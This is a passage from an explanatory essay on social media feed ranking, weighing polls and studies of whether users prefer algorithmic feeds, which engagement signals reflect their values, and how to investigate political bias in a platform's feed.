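
Heavy users may like algorithms because they know them best, or people who like what the algorithm picks may become heavy users. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it, but a single poll can't separate these explanations. Age could also explain the pattern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds and 30% chronological ones, compared with 16% and 57% of older adults. The share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds had risen from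 38% in March 2023.

People don't always use the feed they say they prefer. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed, although they could have switched to the chronological one. A defender of revealed preference would say that people chose the algorithm in practice, while a critic would say that many never changed the setting. YouGov's respondents also differ from the experiment's participants, since YouGov asked about social media in general and not only about X.

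Survey answers are more one-sided when the questions are more specific. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, who believed that divisive and negative posts go viral but shouldn't. This fits the low ratings that Twitter users gave to the political posts chosen for them. But the respectable answer to this kind of question is obvious, which may have influenced the responses.

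### Which signals come closest

In the study of X, reposts best reflected people's values, followed by likes. People seem to use both to publicly endorse posts they agree with. Replies reflected people's values least, yet X's formula still weights them far more heavily than likes. That weighting may suit a company that wants conversation, but the company can't then describe the feed as simply what its users asked for.

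Follows also matched people's values fairly well, though the ranking influences whom people follow. None of these studies tested viewing time separately, but the two-sided model is a reason to distrust it, because people can watch for a long time without valuing what they see.

Platforms can also ask users directly, with a "Show less" button or a short question under a post. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using a service. If that is right, a company doesn't have to choose between its users' stated preferences and its own income. But few people answer the questions, so the answers are harder to predict than clicks, and engagement still dominates most rankings.

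### Objections to stated preference

Asking people is also an imperfect way to test a feed. Sharing a post's values isn't the same as wanting to see it. For example, a woman who cares about nature may want to read a minister's speech in favour of a new coal mine. By the method of Epstein and colleagues, the speech could count as a mismatch with her values, even if it is the most useful post in her feed that day. The question that Milli and colleagues asked comes closer to measuring what people want to see, but "posts like this" could refer to the subject, the author or the tone.

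Survey answers may also describe the person someone would like to be. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the value of a session by the user's reflective preferences, a choice that is as much about ethics as psychology. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may call them a waste of time in a survey and still be right to watch them.

People may also want things that are bad for public debate. In the Twitter study, selecting posts by users' stated preferences removed opponents' posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people set the weight of each value in their feed, and tested them with groups of 141 and 250 people. The feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from their usual feeds. The controls were designed to produce that match, so it doesn't show that such feeds are better for anyone. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which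 everything agrees with a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people would ask for some variety if they stopped to think.

An investigator who suspects political bias can reduce these problems by recording which posts each user was shown and collecting engagement and ratings for the same posts from supporters of both parties. Suppose Democrats often reply to Republican posts, say they don't want them, and still get many of them. A formula that overvalues replies would explain that. If Democrats rarely react to the posts, say they don't want them and still get many, neither their engagement nor their stated preferences explain the feed. The investigator then has reason to examine the supply of posts, the platform's rules and its staff's decisions.
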